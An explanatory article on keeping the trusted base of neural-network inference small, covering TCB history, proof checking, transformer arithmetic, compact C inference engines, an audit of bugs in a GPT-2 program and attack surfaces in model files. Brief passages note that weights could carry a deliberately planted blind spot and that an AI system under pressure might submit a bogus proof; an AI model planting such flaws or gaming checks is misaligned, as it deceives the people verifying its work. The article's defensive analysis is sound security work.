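# Small verified programs for running trained neural networks, with training left outside the trusted base

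## What is a trusted computing base, and why might a trained network need only a small one?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a stated guarantee to hold. The term comes from military computer security in the 1970s, when engineers were trying to protect secrets on shared machines, but it applies to any guarantee about a computer. A trained neural network consists of a short recipe of arithmetic and a large file of numbers, which a separate process called training works out from examples. Running the finished network requires the recipe and the numbers but not the training software. So even a very capable network might run on a TCB small enough for one person to read in full, or for a computer to check against a mathematical proof.

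### The gatekeeper that had to be small

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no operating system on sale could stop a hostile user with ordinary programming access from seizing control of the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) set out an expert panel's solution, a reference monitor that checks a program's attempts to read, write or run something against a list of what its user may do. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every access pass through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

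Anderson applied the size condition to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, and found that its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine completely. Hiring people to attack the system was no substitute. They would find a flaw if they broke in, but if they failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

In *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, Nibaldi (1979) used the term "TCB" for all the access controls in an operating system, and advised designers to exclude anything not strictly related to security. If the TCB is correct, no error in the rest of the system can break the protection policy. The US Department of Defense based its 1983 standard for evaluating secure computers, the "Orange Book", on the same idea, and asked that a TCB be as simple as its job allows.

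Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described the trusted computing base (TCB) as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. They added that a fault outside the TCB may still make the system refuse access it should have granted, but must never make it grant access it should have refused.

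They also explained how a TCB can stay small even when the job is complicated. Deciding whether to let someone in may require searching databases and sending messages to distant servers, but once the evidence is gathered, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies the decision. The TCB then has to include only the checker and the encryption it relies on, while the searching can stay outside.

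### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson illustrates the difference in *Security Engineering* with an employee of the US National Security Agency who is seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted but not trustworthy. Every item in a TCB is trusted in this sense, so each is a liability, including items that nobody has ever examined.

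A proof can make some of those items trustworthy, though rarely all. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the minimal operating-system core that runs with full control of the machine. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, gives its size as around ten thousand lines of code, compared with some 20 million for the Linux kernel, and describes a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The code this proof covers is a verified core.

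The TCB of a system built on seL4 is bigger than that. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors);
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code;
- hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts;
- attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory.

A bug in the start-up code may make the computer fail even though the theorem is still true. On some processors, an automatic tool removes the compiler from the TCB by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C source.

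### A network small enough to run by hand

Suppose a network reads two thermometers, *a* and *b*, and reports how far apart they are. It has two layers. The first computes two intermediate numbers:

h₁ = max(0, 1·a − 1·b)

h₂ = max(0, −1·a + 1·b)

The second layer combines them:

y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂

The six multipliers (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) are the weights. If the thermometers read 3 and 5, then h₁ = max(0, −2) = 0 and h₂ = max(0, 2) = 2, so y = 2, which is the right answer. Running the network like this, with its weights fixed, is called inference. Here it takes six multiplications, three additions and two comparisons with zero, whatever the readings are. A large language model has billions or trillions of weights and uses several more kinds of step, but its designers also fix the steps in advance.

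Training sets the values of the weights. If the last weight, the one on h₂, starts at 0 instead of 1, the network outputs 0 for readings of 3 and 5. The right answer is 2, so the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight. For the last weight the slope is 2 × (0 − 2) × h₂ = −8, and for the other five it is zero in this example. Training moves each weight a little way against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the last weight rises from 0 to 0.8, the output rises to 1.6, and the squared error falls to 0.16.

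Real training repeats this over enormous collections of examples. It needs software to gather and clean the data, compute the slopes and spread the work across many chips. Engineers change that software often, and none of it appears in the three lines of arithmetic above.

### What a proof about a program is

Even this toy example has too many possible inputs to test them all. Its two 32-bit readings allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take roughly 585 years to test at a billion per second.

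A proof covers all of them at once. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, then h₁ = a − b and h₂ = 0, so y = a − b. If *a* is smaller, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = b − a, so y = b − a. In both cases y is the distance between the readings, at least in exact arithmetic. Rounding on a computer complicates the proof.

Formal proofs about software work the same way, but in a language strict enough for a machine to follow. They begin with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. For a program that runs two-layer networks like this one, the specification might be that for all first-layer weights W, second-layer weights V and inputs x, the program returns V·max(0, Wx). The proof is a series of logical steps from the meaning of the program's instructions to that statement. A separate program, called the proof checker, checks each step.

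If a small trusted program checks a proof, nobody needs to trust the person or system that found it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to a certificate in cryptography. A person, an automated procedure or an AI system searches for the proof, and a small "kernel" checks it. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* makes the same point about its own tool, where the search may take a terrible route or contain a bug but cannot turn an unproved statement into a theorem. Lampson and colleagues described the same division of labour for access decisions. This approach is also becoming easier to use. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

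The checker belongs to the TCB, and checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) repaired a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the flaw, but Lean has also recorded a different false proof that both checkers accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that used native_decide, an option that enlarges the TCB by adding Lean's compiler.

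The seL4 developers think a faulty checker is much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about hardware and unproved code. They are probably right about their own proofs, which they wrote in good faith and in a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. A proof from a stranger, or from an AI system under pressure to succeed, deserves more suspicion. For such cases, Lean's documentation recommends that the person who wants the theorem write out its statement separately, in a trusted environment, and use a tool to confirm that the submitted proof establishes that exact statement. Work on the checkers also helps. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, proved parts of Lean's kernel correct and found a bug in the process.

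### The case for leaving training out

With these pieces in place, the argument for a small TCB runs as follows.

Inference is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic steps. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes it as passing an input forward through the network, using the weights in operations such as matrix multiplication, and says that the order and layout of those operations are essentially the model's architecture. If so, the architecture and weights together fully determine the function the network computes. Two training runs that give the same architecture the same weights therefore produce the same network, even if one used buggy software.

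The weights are also data, not code. The inference program only multiplies by them. Changing a weight from 1 to −40 changes the program's answer, but it doesn't make the program open a file, contact another machine or skip a step. Someone may connect the answer to a tool that does those things, but that is a decision about the surrounding system. The training software, which is large and changes often, can therefore be absent when the model runs, and a mistake or break-in there can affect the running system only through the weights.

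Because the specification above begins "for every set of weights", a proof that the program meets it also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. A developer can retrain with new data and new training code without changing the proof, as long as the recipe stays the same. The training software is therefore not in the TCB for the guarantee that the program computes the function its weights define.

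That guarantee answers one question and leaves another alone: is the function an acceptable one?

In the thermometer example, suppose again that the last weight starts at 0, but that every training example now comes from a day when the first thermometer read higher. On all those days h₂ is 0, so the slope for the last weight is also 0 and training never changes it. Training doesn't change the other weights either, because the network already gets every example right, such as outputting 3 for readings of 7 and 4. The developers see a perfect score and install the network. When the thermometers later read 3 and 5, it outputs 0, which means they agree exactly, even though the readings differ by 2.

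A verified inference program would run this network correctly and report 0 for those readings every time, because 0 is the output the weights define. The blind spot here was accidental, but someone could also create one deliberately. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, similarly warns that users may expect things of the kernel that none of its proved properties cover.

The analogy with proof checking, which gives the argument much of its appeal, breaks down here. In Lean, how a proof was found doesn't matter, because the kernel checks the proof against a theorem stated beforehand. An inference program doesn't check its weights against anything, and it runs good and bad ones equally faithfully. Leaving proof search outside the TCB therefore doesn't weaken the theorem's guarantee, but the same is true of training only if the guarantee is about computing the function correctly.

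To guarantee that the network reports how far the thermometers disagree, the TCB must also include the training software and the training data, unless someone can check the finished weights directly. This is easy for the toy network. The two-case argument above checks its weights in a few lines, and the faulty weights fail that check in the case where *a* is smaller. The check is possible because there is an exact formula for how far apart two readings are, but nobody has such a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question put to a language model.

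## Is matrix multiplication all that inference needs?

Matrix multiplication makes up more than 99% of the arithmetic in a small language model, but running one also requires other steps, such as splitting text into pieces, taking square roots and exponentials, and finding the largest of many numbers. These steps matter for a small trusted base because each needs its own routine, which someone has to read or prove correct. Additions and multiplications can replace most of them, usually with some loss of accuracy.

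Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers produces a new list whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. The first layer of the thermometer network did this with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) before comparing the results with zero. The numbers that a network computes from its input are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

### One forward pass through GPT-2

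GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is weaker than current models but has the same basic design. Carlini (2023), in *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, wrote out its whole forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into a score for every possible next token. The small version has 12 layers, 768 numbers for each token, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of up to 1,024 tokens, according to lecture notes from San Diego State University.

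The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Carlini's example, "nicholas" might become "nich", "o" and "las". The method starts from single characters and merges neighbours according to a fixed list, so it involves no matrices.

Each token has a number, and the program uses it to copy a row of 768 values from a table E. It then adds a row from a second table, P, that depends on the token's position in the text:

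x = E[token] + P[position]

Mathematically, the lookup multiplies E by a list that has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Copying the matching row of E gives the same answer and avoids 38 million multiplications.

The list x now passes through 12 layers, which share one structure but have different weights. A layer begins with normalisation, which shifts and rescales the 768 values to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each:

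LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + 0.00001) + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This step is not a matrix product, because it needs a square root and a division.

Three matrix products follow. They turn the normalised list, u, into a query, a key and a value (GPT-2 also adds fixed offsets, which these formulas leave out):

q = W_Q u,  k = W_K u,  v = W_V u

The program cuts each of these into 12 pieces of 64 numbers, one for each "attention head". Within a head, it compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

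s_j = (q · k_j) / √64

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + … + a_n v_n. The scores and the weighted sum can both be computed as matrix products, since the keys and values of all the tokens form matrices, but softmax can't because it requires exponentials and division. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program keeps them in a KV cache and computes new ones only for the latest token.

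Another matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads, and the program adds the result to x. After a second normalisation comes the feed-forward step:

x ← x + W₂ GELU(W₁u)

W₁ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and W₂ shrinks them back to 768. Between these two matrix products, the program applies an activation function to each of the 3,072 numbers separately:

GELU(z) = (z/2) · (1 + tanh(0.798 · (z + 0.0447z³)))

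GELU is a smooth version of the max(0, z) used in the thermometer network. It returns roughly z when z is large and positive, and roughly 0 when z is large and negative.

After the last layer, the program normalises x again and multiplies it by the table E. This final matrix product gives 50,257 logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Carlini's program takes the token with the highest score. Chat systems more often turn the logits into probabilities with softmax and draw a token at random, which requires a source of random numbers. Either way, the program then adds the chosen token to the text and starts again.

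### What newer models add

Most current models simplify the normalisation. Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, give the formula for the usual replacement, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The feed-forward step has changed too. In Meta's Llama models, as Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, describe it, two matrices work side by side and the program multiplies their outputs together:

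W_down (SiLU(W_gate u) ⊙ W_up u),  where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Rotary position encoding replaces the table P. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes the version in Google's Gemma 4. The program pairs up the entries of each query and key and rotates each pair, as a point on a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. After rotation, the positions of a query at 10 and a key at 7 affect their product only through the difference, 3, so attention responds to the distance between tokens. Each rotation is multiplication by a 2-by-2 matrix of sines and cosines, which the program can tabulate in advance. Yu and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

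Routing between experts is a bigger change. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. A small matrix product gives every expert a score, and the program runs only those with the highest scores. One Gemma 4 model uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses 16 of 896 experts for each token.

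Picking the highest scores requires comparing them, and if two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to the other one. The choice of experts also matters. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test on Gemma 4, which normally runs 8 of 128 experts. The test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping the eight highest-scoring experts but weighting them equally raised perplexity by 34%, while picking eight at random raised it by 2,436%.

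### Counting the arithmetic

Multiplying a list of *n* numbers by a matrix with *m* rows takes *mn* multiplications and about as many additions. For GPT-2 small, with a full context of 1,024 tokens and a KV cache, the operations needed to process one token come to:

| Step | Matrix product? | Operations (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Yes | 42.5 |
| Attention scores | Yes | 18.9 |
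| Weighted sums of values | Yes | 18.9 |
| Combining the heads | Yes | 14.2 |
| Feed-forward matrices | Yes | 113.2 |
| Logits | Yes | 77.2 |
| Softmax | No | 0.9 |
| GELU | No | 0.3 |
| Normalisation | No | 0.1 |
| Offsets, other additions, picking the top token | No | 0.2 |

Matrix products take about 284.8 million of the 286.3 million operations, or 99.5%. This is consistent with a rule of thumb in EleutherAI's *transformer math* that a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, which gives 248 million operations for GPT-2 small's 124 million weights. Nearly all the operations beyond that estimate are attention's work on the stored keys and values, which involves no weights.

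The count treats each exponential or tanh as a single operation. If each took ten, matrix products' share of the operations would fall to 98.9%.

Operations other than matrix multiplication account for a small share of the arithmetic but can take up a large share of a chip's hardware. Liu and colleagues cite a chip design in which one softmax unit and two normalisation units used about 1.5 times as many of the chip's dedicated multiplier blocks as a matrix-multiplication unit did. These operations also matter for trust, because a mistake in the softmax routine ruins the output however little time the routine takes. Since matrix products make up most of the arithmetic, systems such as Slalom can save time by sending them to a fast untrusted processor and keeping everything else on a trusted one.

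### Why layers of fixed matrices collapse into one

Suppose someone removed everything except the products with weight matrices. Two layers would then compute

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

and W₂W₁ is just another matrix, which anyone could work out in advance. Two layers can therefore do nothing that one layer can't, and by the same argument neither can a thousand. Adding fixed offsets doesn't help, because they merge into a single offset as well. In GPT-2, the two feed-forward matrices of a layer hold 4.7 million weights, but without GELU between them they would amount to one matrix of 0.6 million.

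Without max(0, ·), the thermometer network outputs 0 for any pair of readings, because its last layer adds the two intermediate numbers, which are then a − b and b − a. Retraining couldn't fix this. When a network consists only of fixed matrices and offsets, its output halfway between two inputs is always halfway between their outputs. Readings of (3, 5) and (5, 3) should both give 2, but a network that got both right would also give 2 for (4, 4), where the thermometers agree and the correct output is 0.

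Attention layers do not collapse into one in this way, even without softmax, because the matrices they multiply are not all fixed. With the softmax, normalisation and offsets removed, a head's output is the sum of (q · k_j)v_j over the tokens so far. Doubling the input doubles the query, the keys and the values, so the output becomes eight times as large, whereas with a fixed matrix it would only double. The output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the input. Feeding it into a second such layer gives degree 9, and 12 layers give degree 3¹², or 531,441.

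Matrix multiplication is therefore not enough if the program can only multiply activations by fixed weights, but a network that also multiplies activations by each other can compute any polynomial. With one squaring step, for instance, it can output (a − b)², the square of the thermometers' disagreement. No polynomial equals the disagreement itself, |a − b|, everywhere, but a theorem Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 guarantees that some polynomial approximates it as closely as desired over a limited range of readings. Outside that range the polynomial may be far off, and this has proved to be the main difficulty in practice.

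### SafetyNets, a test from 2017

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) uses polynomial networks so that a customer can check a cloud provider's work. The server proves its answer to the customer over several rounds of questions, using a method that handles only addition and multiplication of whole numbers modulo a large prime. The networks therefore use z² as the activation function, and they sum the values in each small region instead of taking the largest value, which is common in image networks. Softmax appears only at the end, where the customer can compute it.

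A three-layer network correctly classified 99.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection. A four-layer network reached 75.22% accuracy on TIMIT, a speech-recognition task, but the version with whole-number weights reached 74.3%. Both networks did about as well as otherwise identical ones that used max(0, z). Checking a proof took the customer between one eightieth and one eighth of the time needed to run the speech network, and the chance of missing a wrong answer was below one in a billion.

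Squaring caused trouble even at this depth. Ghodsi and colleagues had to limit the size of the weight updates during training. In a harder version of the digit task, the network had only two squaring steps, but its values still reached about 5.6 × 10²¹ with the finest rounding they tried. That was thousands of times more than the smaller of their two primes allowed, so they had to use coarser rounding. The problem would be far worse in a language model with dozens of layers if it squared its activations in every layer.

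### Polynomial transformers in 2026

Recent work on polynomial language models comes mostly from cryptographers. They want a server to run a model on a user's encrypted text without being able to read it. CKKS, an encryption scheme widely used for this, cannot directly compute square roots, exponentials or divisions, so researchers take an ordinary trained model and approximate those functions with polynomials.

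Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, did this for all 32 layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For softmax they used the identity

softmax(2x)_i = softmax(x)_i² / (softmax(x)₁² + … + softmax(x)_n²)

They first divide the scores by a power of two, making them small enough for a simple polynomial to approximate the exponential well. Each round of squaring and rescaling the weights then has the effect of doubling the scores. For example, scores of 1 and 0 have softmax weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.88 and 0.12, the weights for scores of 2 and 0. Most layers need two such rounds, and the last needs five. The rescaling uses another polynomial, which approximates one over a square root. *MOAI* (2026) approximates the exponential more directly, by computing (1 + x/2^r) and squaring it *r*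 times.

The polynomial version lost little quality. When Fan and colleagues ran it without encryption, its perplexity was 12.79, compared with 12.67 for the original. They measured this on only 1,016 tokens of text, so the result is weak evidence about rare or difficult inputs.

A polynomial is most likely to fail on those inputs. Fan and colleagues ran the model on sample text, recorded the range of values that reached each function, widened it by a factor of 1.2 and fitted a polynomial to that range. They acknowledge that future inputs are not guaranteed to stay within it. A wider range is safer but needs a higher-degree polynomial. At their stricter accuracy setting, SiLU needed an average degree of 64, and the square root in a layer's first normalisation needed about 250.

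Other researchers change the function and retrain the model around it. Liu and colleagues replaced normalisation and softmax with tiny neural networks in models of 14 to 70 million weights. Performance fell almost to chance right after the swap, but retraining brought next-token accuracy to within 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of the originals. A 14-million-weight model trained with the new parts from the start lost 1.4 points. These replacements still need more than matrix multiplication, because they contain max(0, z) and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. *SSA* (2025) reports that a 114-million-weight model scored 27% on a set of difficult science questions with a different scoring function, against 24% with softmax. Guessing would get about 25% on four-choice questions like these, so the result shows only that softmax is replaceable at a small scale.

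A small verified program has less reason than an encrypted one to use polynomials. An ordinary processor can compute square roots and exponentials, and the formulas above need only four functions of a single number: the exponential, tanh, one over *x* and one over the square root of *x*. Polynomials would add hundreds of coefficients per layer to the specification. The proof would also cover a slightly different network from the one the developers trained, and the two would match closely only while the inputs stayed within the range where the polynomials are accurate.

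Lookup tables are a better fit. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-2 small's nonlinear functions with tables left its perplexity unchanged at 29.41. A table with a 16-bit input has 65,536 entries, so a computer can check them all against the exact formula almost instantly.

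## How small can a complete inference program be, and is small code safe code?

The smallest complete inference programs are less than 2,000 bytes of source code, and readable ones for recent models are roughly 1,000 to 2,000 lines. A patient programmer can read that much in a day or two, but reading code does not prove it correct. Carlini's GPT-2 program is about 3,000 bytes long and comes with an explanation of each part, but as printed it runs two of the network's 12 layers with the wrong weights.

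### From 3,000 bytes to 1,750

Carlini's program loads OpenAI's original weight and vocabulary files, holds a conversation, and needs nothing beyond the standard C library. With GPT-2 small, a reply takes a few seconds. The source divides up roughly like this:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Matrix library | 700 |
| Fast matrix multiplication | 300 |
| Normalisation, GELU and similar steps | 300 |
| Transformer | 600 |
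| Splitting text into tokens | 400 |
| Loading the token table | 300 |
| Loading the weights | 300 |
| Input and output | 200 |

The code that splits text into tokens and loads the token table takes 700 bytes, more than the 600 that define the transformer. Together with the weight loader and the input and output code, it makes up almost 40% of the program, and none of it does neural-network arithmetic. A proof about the matrix code alone would not cover this part, which contains most of the program's dangerous faults.

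Cable's *ChatIOCCC* runs a much larger model with less code. Its 1,750 bytes of C run Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion weights, and include a KV cache and support for non-English text. The program was an entry in a contest for deliberately unreadable C, and the judges added two bytes to make it stop cleanly when its input ends. Byte count is a poor measure of a trusted base because shortening a variable's name saves space without reducing the number of steps a reader must follow or a proof must cover.

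Andrej Karpathy's *llama2.c* (2023), one of several small programs he has written that aim to be readable, puts inference for Llama 2 into one C file. By October 2026 the project had accepted 352 changes from 95 people, but none of those changes came in the previous year, and 191 reports and proposed changes were still open. Unchanging code is easier to keep verified, since a proof may need redoing after every change, but it also means that nobody is fixing the problems users report.

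Karpathy's *llm.c* (2024) includes a version of GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C that can both train and run the network. Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026) does both in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries, and describes everything beyond those lines as "just efficiency". An annotated copy, *Micro-GPT art project*, trains a network of 4,192 weights on 32,033 names to generate new ones. Only about 60 of its lines are needed to run the trained network. Most of the others are for training, so leaving training out removes more than half of the code even in a program this small.

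### Small programs for current models

Programs of this kind also exist for newer models. Cable's *qwen3.c*, the readable counterpart to the contest entry, runs Alibaba's Qwen3 models in about 1,000 lines of C, though not the mixture-of-experts versions. Ramos's *Qwen3.5 in Pure C* takes about 1,800 lines for the next generation, partly because Qwen3.5 has two kinds of attention. Some layers use ordinary attention, while others keep a fixed-size matrix as a running memory. At each token, these layers shrink the old contents a little, compare what the memory returns for the current key with the value it should return, and write in a correction. This second kind of attention requires another routine in the program and would require another piece of specification in a proof.

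Very large models do not need very large programs either. *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer* (2026) introduced Colibrì, whose main file had about 1,300 lines of C. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights but uses only about 40 billion for each token. Colibrì keeps the weights that every token needs in memory and reads the experts chosen for each token from disk, so a machine with about 25 GB of memory can run a model that takes up 370 GB. Reading from disk makes it slow. About 11 GB of weights can change from one token to the next, and a disk that reads 5 GB a second would need more than two seconds to load them. The main file also grew, and a later reader counted almost 6,000 lines in it.

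AI tools have also made such programs quicker to write. In 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, took one week to build DwarfStar, an engine for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. He said this would have been impossible without GPT-5.5. DwarfStar had about 12,000 lines of C soon after its release. Its project page, *ds4*, now lists several more models and describes the software as "beta quality". If 12,000 working lines can be written in a week, checking them takes longer than writing them.

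### What the extra code buys

Cable puts the usual size of an inference engine without outside libraries at thousands or tens of thousands of lines. Frameworks are larger. *llm.c* lists PyTorch, the framework researchers use to build and train most networks, at 245 MB and Python itself at another 107 MB. These are installed sizes, so they can't be compared directly with line counts, and much of PyTorch exists for training, but people don't read that much software before running a model.

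Much of the extra code is there for speed. Even Carlini's program uses 300 bytes to rearrange its matrix multiplication into small blocks, so that the processor reuses numbers it has just fetched. Optimizing for graphics processors requires separate routines for each family of chip. DwarfStar, for example, has versions for Apple, Nvidia and AMD hardware. Karpathy limited such additions to *llm.c*, saying he might reject a change that made the program 2% faster but added 500 lines of complicated code.

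Serving many people at once also takes code, but it greatly increases the total number of tokens produced per second. To produce a token, a chip must read every weight the model uses. If those weights take up 10 GB and the memory delivers 100 GB a second, one user can get at most 10 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. With batching, the engine processes one token for each of 16 users together, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it 16 times. This raises the ceiling to 160 tokens a second in total. *ds4* reports about 126 tokens a second across 16 conversations on eight Nvidia cards.

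Batching adds new ways to fail, because the engine has to schedule tokens from different users and keep 16 KV caches separate. If the caches get mixed up, one user's reply may draw on another user's conversation. This can't happen in a program that serves one person, so its specification does not have to rule it out. Karpathy's "just efficiency" is a fair description of the mathematics, but the code that makes an engine efficient can leak private data.

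### Auditing Carlini's program

Carlini wrote the GPT-2 program mostly for fun and made it as short as possible, so it would be unfair to judge it as a secure product. It is useful here because it is short enough to check by hand. The comments below apply to the code as printed in 2023, and the online repository, which Carlini last updated in December 2024, may differ.

The most serious error concerns the order of the layers. OpenAI's file stores them alphabetically by name, so layer 10 comes straight after layer 1. The order is 0, 1, 10, 11, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. To find a layer's weights, the program goes through the names in this order with a counter and records the counter's value when it reaches the right name. For layers 0 to 9 it records the value and then adds one. For layers 10 and 11 it adds one first, and so ends up one place too far along:

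| Layer | Place in the file | Place the program uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 4 |

Layer 10 therefore runs with layer 11's weights, and layer 11, the last layer, runs with layer 2's. The program never uses layer 10's own weights. This would be wrong for any file order, because two layers share one set of weights. Carlini's page shows the faulty lines twice, once compressed and once spelled out, next to a correct description of what they should do.

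The program doesn't crash as a result, because each layer only adds its result to the running list of 768 numbers, but a wrong layer can make the text worse. Carlini warns that the output is "pretty terrible", and a user would naturally blame that on the model being small and from 2019.

The normalisation step contains a much smaller error. To find the variance of 768 numbers, GPT-2 adds up their squared distances from the mean and divides by 768. Carlini's program divides by 767, which is the usual formula for estimating the variance of a population from a sample. The variance comes out slightly too large, and the normalised values shrink by a factor of

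√(767/768) ≈ 0.9993

Queries and keys both depend on those values, so an attention score of 10 becomes about 9.99. The final normalisation shrinks nearly all the logits in the same proportion, which hardly affects their order. Because the program always picks the highest logit, the printed text would change only when two tokens were almost tied. Although no one could notice the difference by reading the text, the program does not compute the function that GPT-2's weights define.

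Comparing outputs with a trusted version is a good way to catch errors like these. *llm.c* comes with a test that runs the same input through its own code and through PyTorch and compares the logits. A test like that would almost certainly have exposed the misplaced layers on the first run. It would have exposed the 767 only if its tolerance were small enough, and the tolerance can't be zero because the two programs round differently.

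Such tests are weaker against faults that appear only on unusual inputs. Carlini's softmax takes the exponential of each attention score directly. If a score were 89, its exponential would exceed the largest number the program's 32-bit format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and become infinity. The next step would divide infinity by infinity, and the result, "not a number", would spread to every logit. Since no comparison with "not a number" is true, the program would then pick token 0, an exclamation mark, repeatedly. The standard remedy is to subtract the highest score from all the scores first, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged and keeps every exponential at 1 or below. Karpathy's 200-line program does this. OpenAI's GPT-2 weights may never produce a score of 89, but a specification that covers every set of weights includes some that do.

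Carlini's program also splits text differently from GPT-2. GPT-2 merges neighbouring pieces in the order of a fixed list, whereas Carlini saves space by looking for the split of each word with the fewest pieces. The results can differ if, for example, the list contains "b c", then "a b", then "c d". Merging turns "abcd" into "a", "bc" and "d", after which no listed merge applies. The split with the fewest pieces is "ab" and "cd". Common words are usually single tokens, so both methods treat them alike, but rarer strings may be split in ways that were uncommon in the network's training data.

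Carlini acknowledges that the search can also take exponential time. A string of 40 letters can be split in 2³⁹ ways, or about 550 billion. Only some of the pieces are real tokens, but a long run of one letter could still keep the program running indefinitely. The program also uses only the first 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, leaving out the last 257. Its list of single characters ends at "}", so it lacks "~". If someone types "a~b", the search finds no valid way to split it, and the program continues with a variable it never set.

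Other faults let the program write outside the memory set aside for its data. While loading the vocabulary, it reads pairs of words into two 999-byte buffers without limiting their length. OpenAI's file contains nothing that long, but a hostile file could, and the excess would overwrite adjacent memory. At best the program would crash, and at worst, on a machine without modern protections, whoever wrote the file could take control of it. A typed line of about 986 characters also overruns its buffer, though only by a few bytes.

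An ordinary long conversation can cause a bigger overrun. When the conversation reaches its length limit, the program should move the newer half of its token list to the front. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, that means copying 512 numbers of four bytes each, or 2,048 bytes. Instead, the code takes the ID number of the token it has just picked and copies twice that many bytes. If the ID is 100, it copies 200 bytes and leaves most of the old text in place. If the ID is 5,000, it copies 10,000 bytes into a list with room for 4,096. About 96% of tokens have IDs above 2,048 and would cause an overrun, although common words tend to have low IDs.

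Someone can find all of these faults by reading the code, which is an advantage over a program too large to read. But a reader who has found ten faults can't tell whether there is an eleventh. In 1972, James Anderson's panel made the same objection to hiring people to attack an operating system. A specification would help even before anyone attempted a proof, because someone would have to state that layer *i* uses the weights of layer *i*, that the variance divides by *n*, and that every write stays inside its own space. The lines that find a layer's weights could not then pass a proof checker, however convincing the explanation beside them.

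### Model files as a way in

The vocabulary fault shows why a model's files are part of the attack surface. People download models from strangers much more readily than programs, even though some model files are effectively programs.

For years, people usually saved PyTorch models with pickle, a Python format that stores both an object's data and instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code before inference starts. A proof about the forward pass would not prevent this. The earlier point that weights are data, not code, holds only if the file format cannot contain executable instructions.

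Newer formats store only data. Safetensors, which Ramos's program reads, lists the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, the format used by the popular engine llama.cpp, can hold the model's dimensions, default text-generation settings and tokenizer as well as its weights, according to Qwen's documentation. It is convenient to have everything needed to run a model in one file, but the engine then has to interpret lengths and sizes that somebody else wrote.

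That interpretation can go wrong even when the file contains no code. In 2025 llama.cpp's developers fixed a flaw that let a GGUF file declare matrices so large that their total size, as the engine calculated it, overflowed to a small number. The engine would then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The same year, vLLM's developers fixed an optional feature that had reintroduced pickle to that large, widely used production engine, this time through the network. The feature linked several machines, which exchanged pickled data over an unprotected connection, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on them.

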